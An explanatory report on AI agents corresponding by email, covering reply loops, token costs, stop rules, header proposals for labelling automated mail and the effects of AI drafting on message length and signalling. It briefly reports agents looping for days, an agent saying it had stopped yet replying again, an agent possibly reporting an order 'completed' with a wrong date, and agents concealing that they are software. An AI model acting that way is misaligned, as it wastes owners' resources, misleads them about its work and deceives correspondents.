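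Only the fourth attempt produced a lasting exchange. The researcher told both agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days. By the time Shapira and colleagues wrote their account, the agents had used about 60,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The conversation had become a joint project to design rules for coordinating agents, and Flux had scheduled a task with no end date to check for Ash's messages.

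This is weak evidence that agents loop by themselves, because the researcher's instruction gave no stopping point and required a question in every message, which set s in the formula close to zero. But a support agent with the ordinary instruction to answer every customer promptly and always offer further help would do much of what Ash and Flux did if the customer's agent had similar instructions.

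The exchange was also too slow to make a mailbox owner suspicious, at about 6,700 tokens a day for nine days. If a typical message had 200 tokens and the total counts only what the agents wrote, they sent about 300 messages, or 33 a day. If the total also includes rereading the conversation before each reply, they sent closer to 23 messages over the nine days.

Another case in the study shows why an agent needs a way to stop as well as a reason to. During an argument with researchers, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it. It had no mute function, so the software kept passing it messages.

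### Missing limits in program code

Developers can set a limit that does not depend on the model, but some leave it out. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 publicly available Python agent projects for missing or ineffective limits. Their tool, IAL-Scan, examines code without running it. Because toolkits express the same behavior differently, it first translates the code into a common description of model calls, tools, stored messages and limits. It then builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others, finds the loops, and checks whether any loop can repeatedly run something costly or keep adding to the stored messages with no effective limit on the whole loop.

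The scan found 340 candidates. A language model narrowed these to 74, which the researchers checked by hand. They confirmed 68, in 47 projects, or about 0.7 percent of the projects scanned. Of the 68, 14 (20.6 percent) were conversations among agents with no limit on turns, 17 were retries with no limit, and 16 were repeated tool calls.

The confirmed cases are loops that the code permits, and no one observed them happening. The scan also missed at least seven real cases, which Hou and colleagues found when they compared it with two other methods. But many agents may never enter the loops their code permits, because the model nearly always stops first.

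A scan like this would probably miss a two-agent thread, because half of the loop is in someone else's program. The buyer's code receives one email and sends one answer, and so does the supplier's. Neither project contains a path back to its starting point unless the analyst also counts the emails between them. Hou and colleagues also exclude conversations whose lack of progress isn't visible in the code, such as two agents thanking each other.

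A developer's limit on an agent can also fail because the programs are separate. Common toolkits can limit the number of steps an agent takes in one run, but if each incoming email starts a new run, the count resets. An agent limited to ten steps per run could still answer a thousand emails. To limit a whole thread, the program has to keep the count between runs.

### Documented loops over email

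There seems to be no named, independently confirmed case of two language-model agents looping over email. Robylon, a company that sells support agents, lists a similar failure among the incidents that support teams should prepare for, in which an agent and an automated sender exchange 4,000 messages before anyone notices. Robylon doesn't name a company where this happened, and the automated sender could be an ordinary ticket system.

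The most expensive example does not involve email. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, a marketing newsletter, retells an engineer's account of two agents that questioned each other for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The figure warrants caution because the newsletter is a secondhand source from a company with something to sell.

The lack of published cases is only modest evidence that such loops are rare. The agents' owners have little reason to report them, and a slow loop of polite, relevant messages may look like a long correspondence.

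### What a long thread costs

Reading usually uses far more tokens than writing. Nylas' sample code gives the model the whole thread before each reply, so that it knows what the two sides have already said. Suppose every message has 200 tokens and one message opens the thread. The first reply then requires reading 200 tokens, the second 400 and the fiftieth 10,000. Fifty replies contain 10,000 tokens of writing, but the agents together read

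200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 255,000 tokens

Doubling the number of replies roughly quadruples the total number of tokens the model processes. The same guide also recommends a method that uses fewer tokens in long threads, in which the model is given a summary of the older messages and only the last three or four in full. The last column of the table assumes four full messages and a 200-token summary, and excludes the tokens used to make the summary.

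| Replies | Tokens written | Read, whole thread each time | Read, summary and last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 8,000 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 255,000 | 48,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 | 98,000 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 4,020,000 | 198,000 |

Email can add to the amount of reading, because many mail programs quote the earlier messages below each reply. If both programs did this and the agents read every stored message in full, including quotations, fifty replies would require them to read about 4.4 million tokens. A developer can avoid most of this by removing quoted text before passing the message to the model.

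### Stop rules

Hou and colleagues advise developers to set explicit limits rather than rely on the model to stop eventually. Every stop rule will end some exchanges that should have continued, so the choice of rule depends on which of those exchanges the owner can accept losing.

A limit on replies is the simplest rule and needs no cooperation from the other side. Nylas' sample agent sends at most ten messages in a thread, then alerts a person. If the other agent sends one answer to each message, the thread cannot pass 20 messages. The rule would interrupt a slow but useful negotiation, such as one where the buyer and supplier settle 12 products one at a time. If ordinary threads average five messages and have a constant chance of stopping after each message, a limit of 10 would cut off about 11 percent of them and a limit of 20 about 1 percent.

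The sample code counts by thread, so an answer that arrives without the In-Reply-To and References lines may start a new count. Counting by correspondent would fix this, but it would also count two unrelated orders from the same customer together. Once the sample agent reaches its limit, it alerts its owner again for every further message in the thread, so another agent that keeps sending reminders could fill the owner's screen with alerts.

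Time limits work best against slow exchanges. A one-week limit would have stopped the conversation between Ash and Flux, which lasted at least nine days, but two programs that answered every two seconds could send 302,400 messages in that week. A time limit therefore also needs a minimum delay between replies. A one-week limit would also cut off a supplier who has to wait three weeks for a factory to confirm a date. Nylas instead recommends that a person take over when someone revives a thread after seven days of silence. That prevents an agent from answering from old information, but it doesn't stop a loop, because a loop never goes seven days without a message.

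A spending limit caps the owner's bill, but it depends on the amount of text, not on whether the exchange is useful. A reading budget of 255,000 tokens covers 50 short replies. If the supplier attaches a 30,000-token contract and the agent rereads it for each reply, the same budget covers only eight. The limit would therefore end the contract negotiation while a long exchange of thanks could continue. If all threads share a budget, one loop can also leave the agent unable to answer anyone else.

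The best rule to apply first is probably that an agent stays silent when the other side has asked nothing new, because this deals with the cause of the loop. The program must let the model choose to send nothing. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had this option in their regular background checks, where they wrote a set phrase if nothing needed attention and the software discarded it. Deciding what counts as a new request is harder. "Let me know if you have any questions" looks like an invitation but needs no answer. An agent that watched only for questions would also ignore a supplier's condition such as "£12 only if paid within 10 days", which changes the deal, and leave him waiting for a reply.

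The last rule is to send a final message saying that no answer is needed, which makes clear that the silence afterward is deliberate. A machine-readable mark that the task is complete would make this clearer still, if both programs used one. But the sender can't stop the other agent from replying, even if only to say thank you. Email has no equivalent of the feature in Anthropic's chat product that, according to Anthropic, lets Claude close a conversation so that the user can send nothing more in it.

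The sender can still follow the rule on its own by leaving that thank-you unanswered. But the rule is risky when the final message contains a mistake. If the supplier's agent confirms 400 units for 14 May instead of 14 March and adds that no reply is needed, a buyer's agent that obeys would leave the wrong date uncorrected. If the buyer's agent does send a correction, a supplier's agent that ignores everything after its own final message will never act on it.

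## Labels and structured formats for mail between programs

If an agent could tell whether a message came from a person or another program, it could treat the two differently, for example by sending programs shorter or fewer replies. The standard label for automated mail is the Auto-Submitted header, which suits out-of-office notices but works poorly for threads between two agents.

One difficulty is that the line records who submitted a message, not who wrote it. Under Moore's standard, a reply written by the buyer's agent should carry the mark if the agent sends it without asking her, but it goes unmarked if she sends it herself, even without reading it.

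Honest marking also works against an agent that needs a reply, so it has a reason to hide that it is an agent. If the supplier's agent asks which entrance the driver should use, a buyer's agent that follows the standard will answer only if the question is unmarked.

The rule against answering marked mail is only a recommendation, and Moore allowed for programs that expect replies. He distinguishes a service responder, which exists to answer requests, from a personal responder, which answers for one person. The supplier's orders mailbox would be a service responder, while an agent that sorts and answers the buyer's own mail would be a personal one. A responder that expects a reply should give an address for it in the Reply-To line, even if another responder reads that address. A responder that directs replies to another responder MUST prevent mail loops, but the standard doesn't give a method.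 A Reply-To address only hints that an automatic answer would be welcome, because people use the same line in ordinary mail.

### Palme's counter

An earlier proposal, *The auto-submitted e-mail header fields* (Palme, 1997), defined three values for the Auto-Submitted line, including one for conversations between programs. Moore's standard kept "auto-generated" and "auto-replied" but dropped "inter-application", which was for an automatic answer to a message that already had an Auto-Submitted line. Palme also intended this value for mail between two programs when no person decides whether to send each message, such as readings that a weather station sends to a database.

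The value came with a number for controlling loops, which starts at 0 and goes up by 1 with every automatic response to an automatic message. If the incoming message has no number, the responder assumes 0 and puts 1 on its answer.

In the five-message example below, the buyer sends the first email herself and leaves the rest to her agent.

| Message | Sender | Mark under Palme's draft | Mark under Moore's standard |
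|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | None | None |
| 2 | Supplier's agent | auto-replied | auto-replied |
| 3 | Buyer's agent | inter-application 1 | Should not be sent |
| 4 | Supplier's agent | inter-application 2 | Should not be sent |
| 5 | Buyer's agent | inter-application 3 | Should not be sent |

When the supplier's agent receives the fifth message, it can tell from the number that the programs have been answering each other for some time. It could then continue, stop or alert the sales manager. If the buyer's agent had started the thread itself and known that a program would read its mail, the first message would have carried a 0 and the fifth a 4.

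A message from a person restarts the count. If the buyer wrote the fifth message herself, it would have no mark, and the supplier's agent would answer it with a plain "auto-replied". The number therefore measures how long the programs have gone on without a person, unlike the total length of the thread. But the count would also restart if she approved a draft without reading it. Palme's examples of unmarked mail even include a message that a program composes after a person tells it to join a mailing list.

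Palme didn't say at what number a program should stop. In an earlier version of his draft, the number counted down and the sender was expected to control loops, but he changed it to count up so that the recipient would control them. If the buyer's agent stopped at 10 and the supplier's at 50, the thread would end at the lower limit, even if neither agent knew the other's.

The number travels with the message, so it would also remain if the In-Reply-To and References lines were lost. Losing those lines can reset an agent's own count for a thread.

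However, it works only if both programs implement it. If the buyer's agent marks every message "auto-replied" but adds no number, the supplier's agent treats each one as 0 and answers with 1, so the count never passes 1. If the buyer's agent leaves off the mark, the count never starts.

The number also limits how long a chain of replies can get, but not how many chains there are. In the doubling loop between Outlook and Mailman, a cut-off of 20 in both programs would still have let through the 1,024 notices of the tenth round. Palme wrote that the number should not replace other protections against loops.

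According to Moore, Palme's proposal passed its final call for comments without significant objections, then stalled over minor ones. Moore based his own definition on the proposal and described his version as slightly simplified. His version omits "inter-application" and the counter.

Two developers could still restore the counter without a new standard. Moore's syntax allows extra parameters after the value and reserves names beginning with "x-" for experiments between consenting parties. An agent could mark its answer "auto-replied; x-count=3", and other responders that follow the standard would still recognize it as automatic mail and stay silent. The developers would have to agree on the parameter's name and on setting aside the rule against answering automatic mail, which firms that trade every week could do fairly easily but strangers could not.

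Gondwana (2026) reports in *Maintenance of the IANA Message Header Field Registries* that the official list of header fields still cites only Moore's standard for the Auto-Submitted field. He recommends adding a reference to a later standard on notification messages, but his corrections don't change the meaning of any field.

### Naming the person behind an agent

*Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026) proposes two new header lines to help people who get unwanted email from an agent ask the responsible person to stop it. Agent-of gives the email addresses of the people responsible for the agent that sent the message. Agent-attribution, which only programs are meant to read, can describe more complicated arrangements of responsibility, such as one agent acting for another. An agent that creates a second agent should pass on the names of the responsible people.

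Both authors work at Google, but this is an individual, experimental draft and not a standard. They published it on 19 June 2026, and it expires on 21 December unless they replace it. It appears to have had only one version so far.

Anyone can type a name into a header, so the draft requires a receiving program to make two checks before relying on the new lines. First, it must verify that a valid DKIM signature covers them. The sending domain creates this signature with a secret key, and others can check it with a public one. Second, the program must check that the responsible person's address belongs to the same organization as the domain that signed. Otherwise a spammer could sign a message with their own domain and name the supplier's sales manager as the person to complain to.

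The domain check would also reject some accurate labels. Suppose the buyer's agent writes from its own @muse.ai address and gives her work address in the Agent-of line. If only muse.ai signs the message, her address fails the check because her employer's domain doesn't match the signing domain. The draft therefore works better for agents that use their owner's domain than for agents with mailboxes from another company.

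A label that passes both checks is still, in Chuang and Gustafsson's words, "simply a claim by the sender". It doesn't show that the responsible person has read the message. A missing label isn't evidence that a person wrote the message either, because nobody is required to add one.

The draft also leaves it unclear whether the lines apply to agents that write emails for a person to send. In one passage, Agent-of means that an agent sent the message, which would exclude an email that the buyer approved and sent herself. Elsewhere the draft calls an agent the "creator" of the email, which could include such a message.

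The draft has no rule about answering labeled mail and no counter, and it doesn't mention the Auto-Submitted line. An agent can therefore identify itself without ending the exchange. A responder that follows Moore's standard checks for Auto-Submitted, so it would answer a message that has only Agent-of as it would any other. An out-of-office program would also reply, and the label would not stop a loop.

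The 1997 and 2026 proposals would work better together than separately. The supplier's agent could use a counter to determine when to stop, and get the address of a person to alert from Agent-of. After ten automatic replies, for example, the agent could write to the buyer herself and ask whether she still wants the order.

### Reasons to disclose or hide an agent

A sender who uses these labels may lose readers. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) followed an exchange on an IETF mailing list. Feng had described using AI to express independently developed ideas, and a reader who recognized the text as a model's had stopped engaging with it. In the draft's section on the reader's view, Farrell argues that recipients of such text can't be confident that they are discussing anything with the apparent sender. He suggests that the only rational response is to treat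 the message like spam.

Feng's account shows what a reader could lose by doing that. Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, uses an AI assistant to find relevant threads, but reads the original messages and decides what to think before asking for a draft in English. Feng then checks that the draft has the intended meaning, sometimes over several rounds, and sends it personally. Feng thinks being open about this makes the practice legitimate.

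Farrell's reaction gives careful users a reason to hide their use of AI, because readers might treat their mail like mail from someone who never checks a draft. The two authors agree that readers can't easily tell AI-assisted expression from AI-replaced thinking. The existing labels wouldn't help much. Neither Auto-Submitted nor Agent-of has a value for text that software drafted and a person checked, and Feng's emails would go unmarked under Moore's standard.

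Hiding an agent has its own risks, since the other party may find out. Farrell lists several signs of AI text, including answers that arrive sooner than a person could have written them. But the software founder kept writing after he found out, partway through a sales exchange, that he was corresponding with an agent. That is only one case, and people may care less about who typed a sales email than about who typed an argument in a technical debate.

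A business that expects to deal with the same people again has a fairly strong reason to disclose that it uses an agent. If the agent misbehaves, recipients can write to the contact in the Agent-of line, when they might otherwise just block the address. A spammer gains nothing from offering that contact. Voluntary labels will therefore probably appear mostly on mail from senders who already supervise their agents, and recipients will learn little about other senders from a missing label.

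A sender's motives would matter less if the company running the agent added the label. That company knows whether its software waited for approval before sending a message, and it could label every message sent without approval. To avoid the label, the user would then have to choose a service that doesn't add labels, instead of leaving out a line.

### How calendar programs reach an end

Calendar programs were arranging meetings by email long before language models existed. When the buyer invites the supplier to a meeting, her program sends an email with a small data file in a standard format called iCalendar. The file contains a unique identifier for the meeting, its time, and a label marking the message as a request. When the supplier presses Accept, his program replies with the same identifier and the status "accepted". Her program then updates her calendar and sends nothing more.

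Meeting rooms often have their own mailboxes, with a program that accepts an invitation if the room is free and declines it if not. As an example of a service responder, Moore gives a calendar service that answers appointment requests by email.

These exchanges are short because the format gives each message a fixed role. A program that receives an acceptance doesn't need to reply, so no thank-you messages follow. If the buyer moves the meeting, her program sends another request with the same identifier and a higher revision number, so the supplier's program can tell which time is current. Programs can also send counterproposals, and two badly designed programs might keep exchanging them, but a program can at least recognize a counterproposal without interpreting prose.

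The same idea would help when the supplier's agent confirms 400 units for 14 May instead of 14 March. If each confirmation had an identifier and a revision number, a corrected one would replace the mistaken one. If the confirmations were in ordinary prose, the thread would contain two with different dates, and each agent would have to work out which was right.

An order is harder to fit into a fixed format than a meeting because it has a price, a quantity, a delivery date and payment terms, any of which can depend on the others.

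### Structured Email

An IETF working group is trying to make data files useful in many more kinds of email. Its charter, *Structured Email (sml)*, notes that software already generates the content of many messages. The group's core draft, *Structured Email* (Happel, 2026), specifies how to add a machine-readable version of that content. Sobieski (2025) describes a single email that would hold ordinary text for a person and data objects for software, including AI assistants.

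A data format for orders could have prevented the gap in the supplier's terms by requiring a starting date for any payment period. The supplier's agent could not then have sent his condition until he had told it when the ten days began.

The buyer's condition shows how such a format could also lose information. She wanted delivery by 14 March but would accept a week later if the price held. If the format had only one field for the delivery date, her agent would probably enter 14 March and leave out the rest. The supplier might then turn down an order he could have delivered on 20 March.

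A message with both text and data can also contradict itself. If the text includes the supplier's payment condition and the data contains only "£12", the buyer and her agent will read different offers. The sending program could avoid some of these errors by generating the text from the data, but that would bring back stiff emails.

The work is unfinished. The core draft reached version 06 on 1 June 2026 and expires on 3 December. Participants were still discussing it on 2 November, according to the IETF's message archive. They have also tried out particular uses. In March, for example, Ben Bucksch posted a video demonstrating a poll for finding a meeting time.

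The group is also working on a machine-readable out-of-office notice, which Happel (2026) describes in *Structured vacation notices*. If such a notice gave the supplier's return date as data, the buyer's agent could wait until then to write again. An agent that understands prose could get the date from an ordinary notice, but the data would also work for simpler programs and would be less likely to be misread.

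AI agents are not a main subject of the group's work. *SML WG* (Melnikov and Gulbrandsen, 2026), the agenda for its July meeting, covers the core draft, quoted text and security but has no item on agents. Participants did discuss agents on the mailing list in August 2025, when Sobieski suggested ways for one person's agent to contact another's. One reply quotes his sample header, which has From-Agent, To-Agent and To-Agent-Task-Hint lines, the last with the value "calendar". He expected that people would want separate folders for messages between agents and wouldn't want their phones to chime when one arrived.

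John Levine, who has worked on email standards for years, saw little need for such labels and formats. In *Re: Structured Email and AI Agents* (Levine, 2025), he replied that one agent can send a message and the other can read it, answer it and file it as already handled. He said he would look for a better agent if one couldn't sort mail or silence a notification by itself. Two days later, he added that people have been sending mail to scripts "forever".

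Levine is probably right about sorting, since each person can tell their own software what to do with incoming mail. But that software can't reliably determine whether a person approved a message before it was sent, so recipients still need senders to label messages honestly, even with a good sorting program.

### Moving the conversation out of email

Sobieski also imagined a more ambitious use, in which agents would meet by email and then continue elsewhere. In his example, one agent writes to another about arranging a meeting and asks how to coordinate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different companies can give each other work.

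In A2A, an agent can turn a request into a task, and every task has a state. States such as "working" and "input required" mean the task is still open. A task that is "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected" is over, and any further work needs a new task. A thank-you message from the buyer's agent after the order was marked "completed" would not reopen the task. Email has no standard mark that closes a thread in this way.

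A final state doesn't guarantee a correct result. The agent doing the work reports the state, so the supplier's agent could mark the order "completed" after confirming it for 14 May. The protocol also doesn't prevent an agent from opening one task after another, but a developer could limit the number of tasks for each order. That is simpler than deciding whether the latest email in a thread of forty contains anything new.

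The best argument for staying with email is that people already have each other's addresses. Before the buyer's agent could use A2A, it would have to find out whether the supplier had an agent that supported the protocol and where to reach that agent. An email arrives whether a person or a program reads the mailbox, and the supplier can take over from his agent in the middle of a thread without the buyer changing anything. This is also why Sobieski wanted email for the first contact.

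Email has practical advantages for the programs too. *Agent-to-Agent Email Communication*, a guide by Muhammad from Nylas, compares it with message queues, which pass messages between programs, usually inside one company's network. With email, an agent at one company can write to an agent at another without any shared system. If an agent crashes, its mail waits in the inbox until it restarts, even if that is hours later. Nylas sells mailboxes for agents and has an interest in this conclusion, but these are well-known properties of email that don't depend on its product.

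Plain email also leaves a record where people know to look. If the buyer wonders what her agent agreed to, she can open the thread or forward it to a colleague. With another protocol, the record might be in a log that only the agent's developer can read. The email thread lacks the two people's original notes, though, so it isn't a full record of what they wanted.

That advantage is smaller if the agents write only structured data. In Muhammad's examples, the body of each email is JSON, a text format that lists named values between braces. The buyer could find the price in it, but she would probably not enjoy reading a long negotiation that way. Happel's approach of sending text and data together would be easier for her to read, provided the two versions match.

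### A script that acknowledges acknowledgements

Structured messages can still cause reply loops if the program handling them ignores the structure. In Muhammad's format, messages between agents have a subject beginning "[agent]" and contain a message type and a "reply_requested" field. Muhammad's guide includes a short script that checks a mailbox every 30 seconds, sends an acknowledgement for each unread message with the right subject, and marks the original as read.

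The acknowledgement's subject also begins with "[agent]". The script reads each message's type only to display it and copy it into the answer. It never checks whether the message is an acknowledgement or whether the sender requested a reply.

The guide runs the script for only one of its two agents, so its own example would end after one acknowledgement. If both agents ran it, a research agent's report would produce this sequence:

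1. The research agent sends "research-complete".
2. The reporting agent sends "ack: research-complete".
3. The research agent sends "ack: ack".
4. The reporting agent sends "ack: ack", and every later message is the same.

At one message per agent every 30 seconds, each report would cause up to 5,760 acknowledgements a day. This is a prediction from the code, and nobody seems to have reported it happening.

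The guide's security advice would not prevent the loop. Muhammad recommends letting each agent write only to the other, which makes it harder for an attacker to trick one into emailing a stranger, but the agents in the loop are already writing only to each other. The service also limits them to roughly 150 messages a minute between them, but the loop runs far slower than that.

If the script also checked that a message requested a reply before answering it, the exchange would end after the first acknowledgement. This is because the acknowledgement has no "reply_requested" field, and a missing field counts as "false" under the guide's instructions for reading messages.

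The field would be less dependable if a language model filled it in. A model that ends every message with an offer of further help might also request a reply every time, and an agent that obeyed the field would keep answering. The developer could instead have the program set the field by message type, requesting a reply to a price inquiry but not to a confirmation.

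## Why messages grow longer when software writes and reads them

A structured message contains only the fields its format allows, but an agent that writes prose has no such limit. Suppose the buyer in the supplier example types a fuller note than before: "400 units at £12, by 14 March; a week later is fine if the price holds. Deliver to the rear entrance and send the invoice to accounts, not to me." Her agent turns this 30-word note into a 220-word email with a greeting, an introduction and a paragraph of thanks, and the supplier's agent then summarises the email in 25 words.

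She could have sent the thirty-word note as it was, since that was an ordinary length for a reply before language models. The World Economic Forum's *9 facts about the way we use email* (2015) gives a median reply length of 28 words for men and 30 for women.

### The cost of one message

The table below assumes that people type 40 words a minute and read 240, that three words make four tokens, and that a word is six characters long, including the space after it. Both people keep a copy of the email, and their software keeps the note and the summary. The figures leave out time to think, the wait for a draft, the models' standing instructions and any earlier messages in the thread.

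| Arrangement | Buyer's time | Supplier's time | Tokens | Characters stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sends the note | 45 s | 8 s | 0 | 360 |
| Agents at both ends, draft unchecked | 45 s | 6 s | 660 | 2,970 |
| Agents at both ends, she checks the draft | 100 s | 6 s | 660 | 2,970 |
| She checks the draft, he reads it in full | 100 s | 55 s | 333 | 2,820 |
| She writes all 220 words, he reads them in full | 330 s | 55 s | 0 | 2,640 |

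The supplier saves just over a second by reading 25 words instead of 30. If the buyer checks her draft, the two of them together spend twice as long as they would have on the note. If she doesn't, they spend about as long as the note would have taken, but nobody has read the email. Siegler (2025) argues in *With AI, Email May Actually Morph Into a Task List* that having to read a draft before sending it largely defeats the purpose of a drafting tool.

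The tokens and storage for a single message hardly matter. At an assumed price of £10 per million tokens, 660 tokens cost less than a penny, while 55 seconds of checking costs 37p if the buyer's time is worth £24 an hour. Tokens matter more in a long thread that an agent keeps rereading.

The agents do much better when compared with the last row. If the buyer would otherwise have written the 220 words herself, and the supplier would have read them all, the agents save the two people more than four and a half minutes, even after counting the time for her check. So the time saved depends mostly on whether anyone needed the long email.

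Word counts also leave out much of the time people spend on an email. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* that office workers without an AI assistant spent an average of about 70 seconds on each email they read. A summary that lets someone skip an email altogether could save about a minute, but one that replaces a 30-word note saves almost nothing.

### Longer messages and more messages

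When the buyer types her own emails, a ten-word sentence takes her 15 seconds to write and the supplier 2.5 seconds to read. She therefore spends more time on a wordy email than he does, which gives her a reason to keep it short. A drafting agent removes the 15 seconds, but the extra sentence may still benefit her by making the email seem friendlier or more thorough. The supplier has no reason to complain, because his agent summarizes the email and he doesn't see its length. She also gets no credit for being brief, since a 30-word email and a 220-word one lead to about the same summary.

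Either person could break this pattern alone. If the buyer sent her note as written, she would save the time she spends checking a draft, and the supplier would lose nothing. But she probably doesn't know whether he reads summaries, and a bare note could seem curt if he reads it directly. The long email is an easy precaution against that. If the supplier stated in his signature that he prefers short notes, she would have much less reason to send it.

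The number of messages grows for a different reason. A seller emails one more stranger if the chance of an order, multiplied by the profit, exceeds the cost of writing. If an order brings £50 in profit and a personal email takes five minutes, worth £2, the seller will write only to people with at least a 4 percent chance of ordering. If an agent cuts the cost to 2p, a 1 in 2,500 chance is enough. Most of the additional emails will go to people who don't want them, and the time those people spend on them costs the seller nothing.

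Voorhees (2026), in *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email*, describes a "tidal wave of AI-generated pitches" that hit his inbox this year. He is the managing editor of MacStories, a website about Apple products and apps, so publicists write to him far more than to most people. The article's title also suggests how growth in the number of messages and growth in their length reinforce each other. A reader who uses an agent because there are too many messages will also stop noticing how long they are.

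### Effort as a signal

Readers used to be able to infer something about a sender from the care put into an email. If a buyer's first inquiry referred to the supplier's products in detail, she had evidently spent time on it, and people seldom spend that time on an order they don't intend to place. Economists call this a signal, following work by Michael Spence in 1973. A signal is informative if sending it is worthwhile for people who have the quality it indicates but not for people who lack it.

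Let B be what a buyer gains if the supplier takes her seriously, and let the two costs be those of writing a careful inquiry. The inquiry separates serious buyers from casual ones when

cost for a serious buyer < B < cost for a casual buyer

Suppose sending a careful inquiry is worth £5 to a buyer. A serious buyer knows what she needs and can write the inquiry in 10 minutes, which costs £4 of her time. A casual buyer would have to look everything up, which would take half an hour and cost £12, so only the serious buyer writes one. With a drafting agent, both costs fall to a few pence. Both buyers then send careful inquiries, and the supplier can't tell from the writing which buyer is serious.

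The best evidence for this comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is very valuable. The researchers used a language model to score how closely each proposal fit the job description. Click records showed how long workers spent on each application and whether they used an AI writing tool that the site introduced in April 2023.

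Before language models became common, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as asking for $26 less, a sizable advantage when prices in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. Higher scores also reflected more effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for a well-fitted proposal fell sharply, and the score no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those with higher scores had taken less effort.

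Galdin and Silbert then built a mathematical model of the market from the earlier data and simulated it without written proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent. Employers in this simulated market learn nothing from writing, so the figures would overstate the effect wherever employers can still learn something from proposals.

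Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also found that AI-assisted writing made cover letters less informative to employers. They used data from the same website, so their study is only partly independent support. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), however, present a theoretical model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* in which applicants' access to AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. It might reduce them, for example, if an employer used to reject good programmers for clumsy English.

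The loss is probably smaller in email between people who know each other. On Freelancer.com, details such as a worker's reputation on the site explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, so employers had little else to judge workers by. A supplier who has dealt with a buyer for years can check whether she paid her last invoice. Among strangers, the problem may be worse in a two-agent thread than in hiring, because the summary also removes the signal. A supplier who reads a two-line summary of an inquiry can't tell whether the buyer spent an hour on it.

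Readers also have reason to doubt genuine effort. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 55 percent said they had passed off AI-generated material as their own. A sender who wants to show that she cares may have to do something software can't easily do, such as visit or telephone. Siegler suggests handwritten letters could come back.

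### Time spent on email in offices

In the best available experiment, office workers with an AI assistant spent less time on email, whereas they might have spent more if easier writing had made messages much longer. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to programs such as Outlook and Word. Half of the 7,137 workers in the trial, who came from 66 large firms, received Copilot for six months. In Outlook, it could summarize email chains, flag messages that needed an answer and draft replies.

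The average worker had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by an average of 1.3 hours, counting people who rarely used it. For those who used it in at least half the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. They replied to almost as many threads, 13.8 a week compared with 14.1 without Copilot. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a saving of about two hours a week from what appears to be the same trial, so estimates may differ between versions of the analysis.

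Part of the saving could come from how Microsoft measures time. An Outlook session begins when a worker opens an email and continues until 15 minutes pass without the worker opening another. Copilot users did their email in fewer sessions, which could reduce the recorded time even if they worked on each message for just as long. The earlier analysis of 56 firms by Dillon and colleagues counted only the time workers spent reading individual emails. By that narrower measure, people who used Copilot at least once a week saved about half an hour. They also read about 24 fewer emails a week, compared with an average of 164 for workers without it, and the conversations they replied to did not get longer.

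Neither analysis could show whether emails got longer, because the researchers had no access to the emails' content. The trial also had few two-agent threads. The median worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it, so most of the mail these workers received presumably came from people who wrote without it. Workers with more such colleagues saved about as much time as the others, but even in that group an average of only 37 percent of close colleagues had Copilot. Three of the later analysis's four authors work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

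*Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Scott Counts, 2026) examined activity records from Microsoft's office programs at several large international companies. Among people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, communication actions rose by 7.1 percent and actions such as writing in Word rose by 21.2 percent, but they read and organized less email. Because these people chose how much to use AI, the changes could partly reflect the projects they were working on.

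French data show more incoming mail but don't establish the cause. Le Fil IA's *L'IA générative, pompier-pyromane de l'infobésité au travail* (2026) summarizes an observatory's report on 29,819 mailboxes in 2025. The observatory is linked to Mailoop, which sells tools for measuring information overload. People received an average of 169 emails a week, 6 percent more than a year earlier, and sent 38, slightly fewer than the year before. Time spent handling email rose by only 1 percent. The additional mail may have come from outside senders, automated systems or longer recipient lists. Le Fil IA's software wrote the summary, and the site published it without human review, so the figures need checking against the original report.

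ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' work, compared 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Its *2026 state of the workplace* reports that their time on email rose by 104 percent. But according to Fortune (2026), time rose in every category of work, by between 27 and 346 percent. Even a 27 percent increase would turn an eight-hour day into more than ten hours. Such a broad rise suggests that something else also changed, such as people's roles or how much of their work the software recorded. Without a comparison group, the data can't separate these explanations, so they are much weaker evidence than the randomized trial.

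### How much longer the messages get

Direct measurements of length come mainly from hospitals, where doctors answer patients through a messaging system that resembles email. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) examined 10,679 replies by 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health in 2023. Of these physicians, 52 volunteered to receive AI drafts, and about half of the volunteers started three weeks after the rest. The other 70 physicians continued without AI drafts.

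Physicians' replies to patients became 17.9 percent longer with AI drafts. Physicians also took 21.8 percent longer to start a reply, probably because they now had a draft to read as well as the patient's message. They spent 5.9 percent less time on the reply itself, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

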